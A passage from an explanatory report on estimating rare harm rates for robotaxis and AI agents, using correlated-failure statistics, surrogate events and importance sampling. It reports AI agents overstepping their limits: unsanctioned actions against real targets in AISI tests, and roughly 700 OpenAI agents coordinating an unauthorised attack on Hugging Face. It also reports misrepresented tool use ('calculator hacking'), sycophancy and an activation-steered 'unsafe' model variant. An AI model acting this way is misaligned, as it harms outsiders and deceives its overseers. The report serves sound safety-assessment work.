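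The developer has to estimate the shape from more frequent events, because every count in a clean record is zero. If minor faults averaged 20 per deployment with a variance of 220, for example, the variance formula would give a shape of 2. The serious harm might still be more clustered than the minor faults.

### Why copies fail together

Unlike a thousand human workers, a thousand copies of a model have the same tendencies and knowledge. If they also have the same instructions, tools and permissions, an unusual situation that causes one copy to fail will probably cause many to fail. Their outputs still vary because they are generated partly at random, so the correlation between failures is usually below 1.

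*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why ordinary software fails repeatedly. The inputs that cause failures often lie close together, so a system that meets one tends to meet more. A first failure can also corrupt the program's internal state, or conditions may become steadily harder. All three can affect an agent within a long run, since it keeps building on its earlier mistakes.

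Settings can raise the risk across a whole deployment. In its system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI writes that the model sometimes goes beyond what the user intended because it is too persistent. The company suspects that the highest reasoning setting, which its employees commonly use, contributes to this. Instructions that emphasise persistence can make it worse.

### Testing with doubts about independence

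Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Zhao and colleagues applied to road testing, to tests that may be correlated. They use a model in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous test failed. Let x be the overall failure rate and λ the chance that one failure follows another. The tests are independent if λ equals x. If x is small, the chance of n tests without a failure is about:

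exp(−n × x × (1 − λ))

The upper bound is then 3/(n(1 − λ)). If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the bound is ten times the rule-of-three figure of 3/n. The bound rises as λ approaches 1, until a record with no failures rules out almost no failure rates.

The assessor does not know λ and states only how confident they are that tests are independent or correlated. The calculation again uses the least favourable prior that fits what the assessor has stated. Salako and Zhao illustrate the method with a nuclear plant's safety system and self-driving cars.

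They find that testing is futile unless the assessor starts with enough confidence, because a long clean record eventually makes the assessor less confident. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails independently in 1 of 10,000 tests. Otherwise, there is a 1% chance that the system fails every test and a 99% chance that it fails none. After 10,000 clean tests, the assessor's confidence in the better system falls to 77%, and after 50,000 to 6%, because the better system would probably have failed by then, while the all-or-nothing system would still have a 99% chance of a clean record.

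This also explains another of Salako and Zhao's findings, that an assessor can be more confident after seeing some failures than after seeing none. If exactly one of the 10,000 tests failed, the assessor could rule out the all-or-nothing system. In most cases, though, they find that each additional failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed.

They also find that assuming failures are independent is sometimes the cautious choice. Ten failures in a row are much stronger evidence against a system if each happened independently than if the first caused the other nine.

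Agents should be tested under varied conditions. Ten thousand runs spread over a hundred combinations of tasks, tools and instructions protect better against a shared cause of failure than ten thousand runs of one combination.

### AISI's 122 runs

The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a real example of linked failures. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

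Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. That average conceals large differences between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions | Share of runs, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% (10–36%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% (0.1–15%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% (0–8%) |
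| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8% (4–15%) |

The overall figure therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. The last group averaged fewer than nine runs per model, so its clean record is weak evidence about any single model.

The actions were not independent. If Mythos 5's 17 actions had fallen at random among its 43 runs, they would have affected about 14 runs, with about a 1 in 3,000 chance of affecting nine or fewer. AISI examined the runs and also concluded that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents". Most came from one agent's sustained activity.

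The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left material on a public website that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its intended limits. If such links doubled the variance, the 122 runs would provide only as much information as 61 independent runs, and the interval would widen to about 3% to 18%. But the links did not make every run fail. Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs, and AISI reports that some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

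A record of agent runs may also show no harm only because nobody has checked it. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. Until it finishes the audit, it cannot count those evaluations as harm-free exposure.

### One event or 700

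The links were much stronger in an incident earlier that month, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on a shared message board without permission. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, gives the number of agents as about 1,200 in a summary with the same title, each in a separate sandbox (an isolated computing environment). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 700 of them took part in the attack, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

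An analyst who treated the agents as independent would estimate that 58% of such agents join an attack, with an interval of 56% to 61%. That interval is too narrow because the agents influenced each other. Even with a correlation of 0.01, a group of 1,200 has a design effect of 13, so it provides as much information as 92 independent agents, and the interval would be 48% to 68%. With a correlation of 0.5, the group would provide as much information as two independent agents.

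To estimate how often such attacks happen, an analyst should count this as one event. The agents worked on the same evaluation in the same week and coordinated through the same board, and 700 separate attacks would probably not have happened without that common cause. For the same reason, the 500 or so agents that did not take part do not count as 500 separate trials without an attack. The estimated rate then depends on how many comparable evaluations have taken place. One event in 100 evaluations would give an upper bound of 4.7%, and one in 10,000 would give 0.05%.

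The number of agents, 700, still matters for estimating damage. If one evaluation in 100 led to an attack by 700 agents and the other 99 led to none, the average would be seven attacking agents per evaluation. An operator who prepared for seven would be unprepared for an attack by 700. Operators therefore need to estimate both how often such events occur and how large they become. More exposure improves the estimate of frequency, but a single event provides little information about how large others could be.

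Both incidents also weaken the usual case for starting small. A robotaxi can hurt only people near its route, so restricting the route limits the danger. These agents were still in testing and had no public users, but they could reach outsiders over the internet. Limiting an agent's access and permissions may therefore contain harm better than limiting its number of users.

### From permissive tests to ordinary service

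AISI's 8% comes from tests meant to find out what the models could do, so it doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave for ordinary customers. AISI gave the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and did not tell the agents to avoid real targets. It says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

To convert such a result into a rate for ordinary service, an analyst needs to know how often similar conditions arise there. Let f be the share of ordinary runs with those conditions:

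ordinary rate = f × rate under those conditions + (1 − f) × rate under all others

If f were 1 in 10,000, the permissive conditions would contribute about 8 bad runs per million, with a range of 4 to 15. But nobody has published a value for f, and the test gives no information about the rate under other conditions. The test is mainly useful for showing that the behaviour is possible and revealing its causes.

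Developers can measure ordinary rates more directly by replaying real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. Researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove its last answer, and have the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the rates.

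The forecasts were fairly close for most kinds of misbehaviour, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service. A rule-of-three bound from the simulation would not have allowed for these differences.

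The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour also changed over time, varying more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. This is another reason to doubt that harms follow a Poisson distribution with a constant rate, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of the variation.

Replaying past conversations also requires a large sample to find rare faults. Before the GPT-5.4 test, Williams and colleagues set a detection threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour, the same as the rule-of-three bound for 100,000 conversations without a failure. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

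### What internal use can bound

Developers often use new agents internally before release, which gives them a first stage with detailed records. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI grades the misbehaviour of its internal coding agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI found more level 3 actions with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the previous model, GPT-5.5, but describes the rate as low. It has not seen any level 4 actions from GPT-5.6 Sol.

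How reassuring that is depends on the number of runs and how strongly they are linked. The next table shows what we could conclude from three published sample sizes if none of the runs contained the harm. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic studied the largest sample, about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by members of the public.

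| Clean record | Bound if runs are independent | Bound with shape 1 | Bound with shape 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54,000 internal tasks | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 270 |
| 120,000 internal runs | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 600 |
| 400,000 public sessions | 1 in 133,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Counting actions would make these records look far stronger, but the resulting bound would be correct only if the actions were independent. An agent's run at OpenAI can include hundreds of tool calls. At 200 per run, 120,000 runs would contain 24 million actions, and the rule of three would give a bound of 1 in 8 million actions.

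Clustering by user makes less difference in Anthropic's sample. The 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions each. Even if all of a person's sessions succeeded or failed together, the sample would still cover 235,000 independent people, and the bound would be 1 in 78,000 people. But all the sessions used one company's agent, so the sample is much weaker evidence against a fault in the agent itself.

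The strength of evidence from a comparison between models also depends on the counts. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the counts were three and six, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in Astra's favour 25% of the time. If they were 20 and 40, that would happen less than 1% of the time. Both calculations assume the flags are independent, and the evidence would be weaker if they were clustered.

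As in the chatbot launch described earlier, public runs in a large release would soon outnumber the internal runs, which limits the assurance that even a harm-free internal stage can give. If 120,000 internal runs included none that were harmful and the public then started a million runs a day, the rule-of-three bound would still allow up to 25 harmful runs a day.

Employees may also use an agent differently from how customers do, so OpenAI treats its internal results as an additional signal about risk within the company, not as a direct measure of the model's safety outside it.

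## When the software, the setting or the users change

The calculations so far assume that every mile or conversation carries the same risk. But during a rollout, the developer updates the software, the service moves into new places, and different people start to use it. Any of these changes can alter the harm rate, so exposure from before a change cannot simply be added to exposure from after it.

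### Counting all past exposure or none

Suppose a robotaxi company drives 8 million miles without a serious injury, updates its software, and drives another 2 million without one. Counting all 10 million miles gives an upper bound of 0.3 serious injuries per million miles. Counting only the miles since the update gives a bound of 1.5, and would have given no bound at all on the day of the update.

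IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and the conditions of use were identical, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They consider this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. A company that followed the rule and updated its software every 2 million miles could never get its upper bound on the rate of harm below 1.5 per million miles, however far its cars drove.

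Counting everything is justified if the company knows that the new version's harm rate is no higher than the old one's. Each old mile then carried at least as much risk as a new one, so driving it without harm is at least as good evidence. If the new rate could be up to c times the old rate, an old mile is worth 1/c of a new one:

upper bound = 3 / (new exposure + old exposure/c)

| What the company knows about the update | Equivalent new miles | 95% upper bound per million miles |
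|---|---|---|
| It is no worse | 10 million | 0.3 |
| It is at most twice as dangerous | 6 million | 0.5 |
| It is at most ten times as dangerous | 2.8 million | 1.1 |
| Nothing | 2 million | 1.5 |

Counting no exposure from before a change matters more for some harms than for others. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles between March and June 2026, apparently without adding a serious-injury crash to their record. Even if the company had replaced all its software in March, that quarter alone would put the upper bound on its serious-injury crash rate at about 27% of the human rate. For deaths, a quarter without one would give an upper bound of almost 6 per 100 million miles, about five times the national rate.

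The developer of a large chatbot loses very little by replacing its model if harms are visible immediately, since users send 30 million new messages within minutes. But if a harm takes six months to come to light and the developer replaces its model every three months, it will retire each model before it knows how safe that model was.

### Uneven risk within the exposure

A safety record can also be misleading when nothing about the system changes, because some exposure is much more dangerous than the rest. Suppose 1% of the exposure is in a dangerous setting. After n units without harm, the overall upper bound is 3/n, but only n/100 of those units were in the dangerous setting, so the upper bound for that setting is 300/n. After 10 million miles without harm, the bound for the dangerous setting is 30 harms per million miles.

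Suppose the true rate is 10 harms per million miles in the dangerous setting and zero elsewhere. With 1% of the driving in that setting, the average is 0.1 per million, and the fleet has a 37% chance of completing its 10 million miles without harm. If the next stage puts 20% of the driving there, the average rises to 2 per million. The same cars and software would cause 20 harms on average in the next 10 million miles, although the overall bound from the first stage allowed only three.

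An operator can allow for this if it knows the shares. In the worst case, all the risk lies in the dangerous setting, so when that setting's share of exposure rises from s to t, the upper bound rises in proportion:

upper bound for the next stage = (t/s) × 3/n

In the example, this gives 6 per million miles. If the earlier stage had no exposure to the setting, s is zero and the record gives no bound for that setting.

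Freeways were a new setting for Waymo, whose cars first used them without a safety driver in 2024. Starting in early April 2026, its cars in California and Arizona drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones more than a dozen times, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Tens of millions of miles on surface streets could not have shown how the cars would respond to a closed freeway ramp.

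New cities bring new weather as well as new roads. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio and was swept away, as Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports. San Antonio is not among the five cities in the company's published mileage. Waymo then recalled about 3,800 cars because they could enter flooded roads with higher speed limits. A new vehicle model can change the risk even on familiar roads, since its sensors and brakes may differ.

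A new tool can change an AI agent's risk, just as a new road can change a robotaxi's. In the sample of almost a million tool calls described earlier, about 0.8% were irreversible. Suppose none of the calls had caused harm and the developer then added a payment tool that raised the irreversible share to 8%. The upper bound would rise from 3 to 30 harms per million calls, even though the model was the same.

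Releasing a chatbot to a wider public changes the mix of conversations. A trial among programmers might include few conversations about relationships, where a chatbot has more potential to distort a user's beliefs. If the share of such conversations rose from 1% to 5% at the public release, any harm specific to them would become five times as frequent. A trial that admitted only adults would not measure the rate of harm to children.

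Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show that an average can hide poor performance in rare conditions. They tested an object detector on a public set of driving images and sorted the results by weather and time of day. The detector found 65% of the people in the images overall, but only 5 of the 22 who appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. Those 22 were fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the images, so leaving them out would have changed the overall figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

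These are detection rates for a research model, and missing a person in an image does not mean anyone would be injured. With 22 cases, the true detection rate in fog could be anywhere from 8% to 45%. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting use in such conditions or collecting more data there. An operator cannot split its record indefinitely, because if it divides its exposure equally among 100 settings, the bound in each is 300/n even if the system is equally safe in all of them. It therefore has to choose the divisions beforehand, based on known hazards.

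### How much an old record can contribute

An assessor may have good reasons to think a change was harmless, but is rarely certain. Salako and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference by letting the assessor state a probability that the new version or setting is no worse than the old one.

In their example, a company has driven in one city without a death and moves to another. It wants 95% confidence that its death rate in the new city is no higher than 1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. Beforehand, it is 90% confident that the rate in each city is at most a hundredth of that. Without evidence from the old city, it needs to drive 75.5 million miles in the new one without a death. The next table, calculated from their formulas, assumes the company is also 95% confident that the new city is no more dangerous for its cars than the old one.

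| Miles without a death in the old city | Miles without a death needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The old miles greatly reduce the requirement up to 460 million, but beyond that it rises again. This happens because the company's stated beliefs don't rule out that the cars are extremely safe in the old city and slightly too dangerous in the new one, and a longer old record makes this possibility more probable relative to the others. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience would not support such a belief. They answer that the assessor has to find and state the evidence against it, because the calculation cannot supply that evidence.

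The result also depends heavily on how confident the company is that the change was harmless. If it is only 80% confident, the formulas give no reduction, however many miles it drove in the old city. Salako and colleagues say that assessors should base this confidence on how often similar changes have made systems less reliable. They also warn against choosing whichever form of the assumption gives the best result.

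In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply the same idea to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. They count exposure in scenarios, short sequences of traffic events. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They also assume 80% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 of 10,000 scenarios in each season. They then ask how confident an assessor can be that it fails in at most 1 of 1,000 summer scenarios. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones.

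An exchange rate of eight to one is modest, given how favourable the example is. The car and its software do not change, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The car also moves from harder conditions to easier ones, while rollouts usually go the other way, from quiet streets to dense ones or from a few selected users to everyone. For such rollouts, the assumption that the new setting is no worse would be wrong.

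The earlier formula with c is more suitable for a harder setting. Human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. If a robotaxi's risk rose in the same proportion, Waymo's 92 million miles in Phoenix would count as about 27 million in San Francisco. But the ratio for human drivers may be a poor guide to c, because robotaxis and people have trouble with different situations. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Most human drivers have little trouble with either.

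### Updates that did not work as intended

Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded another six. Waymo said it had installed a software fix in every affected car by November 2025. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after that date.

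The timing of the incidents shows that the fix did not eliminate the fault, but it does not show that the update made the cars worse. The fleet was growing quickly and drove more than 100 million miles between the fix and the end of June 2026, so a large share of the incidents would have come after the fix even if it had done nothing. Schools and regulators may also have looked for violations more carefully once they knew about the problem. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

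The freeway problem followed a similar course. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May 2026, changed the software to keep cars out of construction zones, and issued a recall in June. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company then stopped using freeways nationwide and issued another recall, but was still working on a remedy. Waymo said nobody had been hurt in these events.

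An assessor who was 95% confident that either fix had removed its fault would have been too optimistic. A weaker assumption is that an update is no worse than the version it replaces, and both fixes may have satisfied it. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o violated it by making the model sycophantic. It would have been a mistake to count the old version's billions of messages as evidence that the update was safe, because the fault did not exist when those messages were sent.

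### What the records have to contain

To carry evidence across a change, an operator needs to know which version was running during each mile or conversation, under what conditions, and what kind of failure occurred, if any. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a program that monitors a self-driving car and decides whether to interrupt its planned movement. The program can fail by interrupting needlessly or by missing a danger.

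Whether the records distinguish the two types of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but then it can greatly change how much more evidence is needed. In one example, a program makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. If the assessor knows the type of failure, the program needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. If the assessor knows only that it failed, the calculation requires about a thousandth as many.

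The smaller figure is too optimistic. A program that meets its overall target might almost never fail in one particular way, so a failure of that type would be strong evidence that the program is worse than believed. Even a cautious calculation cannot recover this evidence from records that omit each failure's type.

The calculation assumes that decisions are independent and that reviewers classify every outcome correctly. It also assumes 90% initial confidence that the failure rate is very low, and a tiny minimum probability for each type of failure. Salako and Muhammad say their results, unless extended, apply only between significant software updates or changes of environment.

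### Repeating a stage until it is clean

When a stage produces a harm, operators usually try to fix the cause and start again. If they count none of the earlier exposure, each new attempt has a 5% chance of passing a system at the threshold rate. Restarting therefore inflates the error, as repeated looks at one dataset do, even though each attempt uses new data. If the fixes have no effect, such a system's chance of passing at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for five attempts.

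| True harm rate, compared with the threshold | Passes the first attempt | Passes within five | Passes within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 22% | 72% | 92% |
| Equal | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| Twice | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |

Repeated attempts therefore help systems close to the threshold much more than very dangerous ones. They also lead to more harm. Even if the operator ended each attempt at the first harm, a system at the threshold rate would cause 4.3 harms on average over up to five attempts. To keep the chance of wrongly passing such a system at 5%, an operator that allows five attempts has to make each stage 53% longer, requiring 4.6/r of exposure without a harm instead of 3/r.

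Discarding earlier attempts can let a system pass when its full record would fail it. Suppose a system passes if the upper bound on its harm rate is no more than 1 per million miles. Four attempts each end in a harm after a million miles, and the fifth covers 3 million without one. The last attempt alone gives an upper bound of 1 per million, so the system passes. Counting all the attempts gives four harms in 7 million miles and an upper bound of 1.3 per million, so it fails. An operator should not be free to decide afterward whether to count past exposure, because it could then count only the exposure that helps its case.

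The operator can reply that each fix made the system safer, so harms that occurred before a fix no longer reflect its current risk. If so, repeating the stage is much less of a problem. Suppose a system starts at four times the threshold rate and each fix halves its rate. It has only about a 5% chance of passing while its rate is still at or above the threshold, nearly the same as in a single test. If it starts at 1.5 times the threshold and each fix removes only a tenth of the remaining risk, that chance is 9%.

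But the clean final stage could also be luck, so it doesn't show that the fixes worked. A dangerous fault that got through development and testing is also a reason to expect others. Salako and colleagues caution that reassessing a repaired system from scratch may be too optimistic if it ignores what the fault implies about the assessment's assumptions.

Testing the fix directly gives better evidence. Engineers can replay the recorded event and many variations of it, including some that the people who wrote the fix have not seen. For a chatbot, this requires new prompts, because a model trained on the old ones may have learned to handle only those. The operator also has to repeat its other tests to check that the fix has not caused a new fault.

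After release, the operator can count encounters with the same hazard instead of total miles. If cars had illegally passed 2 of every 1,000 stopped school buses before a fix, 1,500 encounters without a violation after it would rule out the old rate. Showing that the fix had cut the rate at least tenfold would take 15,000 encounters without a violation. The fleet might meet that many buses long before it had driven enough miles to bound the rate of injuries to children.

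## Learning from events short of the harm

An operator can learn about a rare harm without waiting for it to occur by counting milder events, simulating dangerous situations, or measuring how close each use came to a failure and extrapolating. For example, counting a robotaxi's violations at stopped school buses can reveal a fault before a child is hurt. These methods need less exposure because each adds an assumption, and if that assumption is wrong, collecting more data of the same kind usually does not correct it.

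### Surrogate events

A surrogate event is a frequent, less serious event that an analyst uses to estimate the rate of a rare, serious one:

serious rate = surrogate rate × share of surrogate events that turn serious

Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles and has 40 collisions, none with a serious injury. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 serious crashes per million miles, about seven times the human rate. In an older record from similar cars, four of 800 collisions were serious (0.5%). Multiplying this share by the new fleet's 20 collisions per million miles gives an estimate of 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, about half the human rate.

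Both factors are uncertain, and their errors combine:

relative standard error ≈ √(1/collisions in the new stage + 1/serious cases behind the share)

| Collisions in the new stage | Serious cases behind the share | Estimate per million miles | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.04–0.28 |
| 400 (ten times the miles) | 4 | 0.1 | 0.04–0.27 |
| 40 | 40 (ten times the older record) | 0.1 | 0.06–0.16 |

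The surrogate lowers the upper limit from 1.5 to 0.28, but that is still above the human rate of 0.21. Driving ten times as far would hardly lower it further, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the four serious cases in the older record.

The analyst has to estimate the share from data outside the new stage. If the estimate comes from the same 40 harmless collisions, its upper bound is 3/40. Multiplying that by 40 collisions in 2 million miles gives 3 in 2 million miles, the same bound that the rule of three gives from the mileage alone. The same applies to AI agents. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's less serious misbehaviour (level 3 on OpenAI's scale) cannot by itself lower the upper bound on level 4 actions, of which OpenAI has seen none.

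### When automation changes the share

Among human drivers, the rate of injury crashes predicts the rate of serious-injury crashes fairly well. In the benchmarks that Waymo uses, the rate of injury crashes is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. But the share of those crashes that involve a serious injury is similar, at about 6% in San Francisco and 5% in Phoenix. An analyst who applied Phoenix's share to San Francisco's injury crashes would estimate San Francisco's rate of serious-injury crashes with an error of no more than about a quarter.

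The share of injury crashes that are serious among human drivers is too high for Waymo's cars. That share is about 5.7% across Waymo's five cities, and at that rate the fleet's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones. There were three, and chance alone would produce three or fewer less than 1% of the time. Almost half of the fleet's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, which may be milder than the intersection crashes that the cars mostly avoid.

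In this case the surrogate would have made the cars look more dangerous than they were, but it could also make them look safer. Uber added a one-second delay before emergency braking, which would have reduced needless hard stops, so a count of hard braking could have fallen while the car became more dangerous to pedestrians. The fleet's earlier minor crashes also did not point to the fault that killed Elaine Herzberg.

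Disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the automated car, have a similar weakness. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, 2019) analysed 51 months of disengagements from Waymo's tests. They fitted several models of how software improves, checked each model's past forecasts, and corrected later forecasts for the errors they found. They conclude that such forecasts could help a company plan its tests.

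But they also warn that it is wrong, and potentially dangerous, to treat disengagements per mile as a measure of safety. A company judged by this number has a reason to lower it by telling drivers to intervene less. Better automation may also make drivers trust the car more and pay less attention, so they miss some moments when they should intervene. Disengagements would then fall even if those moments had become more dangerous.

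Engineers can also collect failures that could not have hurt anyone. In shadow mode, a new component processes live data from the car's sensors but does not control the car. Herd and colleagues call its outputs "safe probes" and use them to estimate a separate failure rate for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night. If the conditions are unclear, they divide the result among the possible combinations according to their probability.

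Shadow mode exposes a component to real traffic, but the component's mistakes are only surrogates for crashes. The car never acts on the component's output, so engineers cannot observe how other drivers would have reacted or whether another part of the system would have corrected the mistake.

### Simulation and importance sampling

A simulator can create dangerous situations as often as engineers want. They then have to correct for the artificial frequency, which they do by importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) its probability in the simulation. Each simulated harm counts with the weight p(x)/q(x):

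estimated harm rate = sum of the weights of all simulated harms / number of simulations

Suppose a pedestrian runs out from behind a van in 1 of every 10,000 drives, the car hits the pedestrian in a tenth of these cases, and it never crashes otherwise. So the true rate is 1 crash in 100,000 drives. The table compares two ways of simulating 10,000 drives.

| | Situations as frequent as in real use | Pedestrian in half of all drives |
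|---|---|---|
| Drives with the pedestrian, on average | 1 | 5,000 |
| Crashes, on average | 0.1 | 500 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/5,000 |
| Standard error, relative to the true rate | 316% | 4.4% |

With realistic frequencies, there is a 90% chance that no simulated drive ends in a crash. Importance sampling gives an estimate accurate to within a few percent. Reaching that accuracy without it would take about 53 million simulated drives.

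Now suppose the car also crashes whenever it meets a closed freeway ramp, which happens in 1 of every 100,000 drives. The true crash rate doubles to 2 in 100,000. If the engineers never thought of this case, q is zero for closed ramps, and the estimate stays at 1 in 100,000. More simulations would narrow the margin of error around this wrong number.

A partial remedy is to run some of the simulated drives with events at their realistic frequencies. If a tenth of the drives are run this way, a closed ramp appears about once in a million simulations and has a weight of 10. The estimate is correct on average, but 10,000 simulations have only a 1% chance of including a closed ramp. If one did appear, the estimate would jump to about 1 in 1,000, fifty times the true rate. This remedy doesn't help if the simulator cannot generate closed ramps.

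### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have adapted these methods to language models, where the "situation" is the user's prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced the problem of low-probability estimation, which is to estimate how often a model will show a behaviour on a given distribution of inputs when the behaviour is too rare to find by ordinary sampling. One reason they give for studying the problem is that some behaviours would be unacceptable if they happened even once during a model's deployment.

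They worked with very small models and a very simple behaviour, in which the model picks one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely next one. They selected tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured with 4.3 billion runs. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, in which the token would almost never appear under ordinary sampling.

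Importance sampling did best. It searches for inputs that lead to the token and weights them as in the driving example. But if the search finds no such input, the estimate will probably be zero, the same as for a model that never produces the token.

Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which needs no example of the behaviour. It records the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) just before the output, splits each run's activations into two parts, and recombines parts from different runs as if they were independent. The 65,000 runs provide over four billion combinations, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the token. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

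Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, confirm both weaknesses. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns zero, while recombination tends to overestimate because the parts are not independent. They propose splitting the rare event into steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be the last of six steps, each reached in a tenth of the cases that reached the step before. With 1,000 independent samples at each step, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need 18.5 million samples to match that.

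In practice the samples are not independent, because each step starts from copies of those that passed the previous step. Parulekar and Liu also generate new activations from a fitted distribution, which may differ from the real one. Their method was usually more accurate than recombination when over- and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could score better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic risks may therefore prefer recombination.

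Splitting can also work without access to a model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied it to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They started with randomly generated prompts, kept those with the longest answers, varied them, and repeated this until the answers were extremely long. As few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. But the prompts are constructed mathematically from another language model, and changing that model changes the result. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are reference measures for comparing models and do not estimate how often such long answers occur in real use.

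The examples so far involve rare prompts, but a model can also give a rare answer to an ordinary prompt, because it generates answers partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied harmfully at least once with 74% of them.

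To reduce the sampling needed, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its activations away from refusal. They sampled harmful answers from this version and weighted each by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. The estimates agreed with those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. To make sure that any answer the original could give has some chance of being sampled, they can blend the two models' probabilities or let the original finish answers that the unsafe version began.

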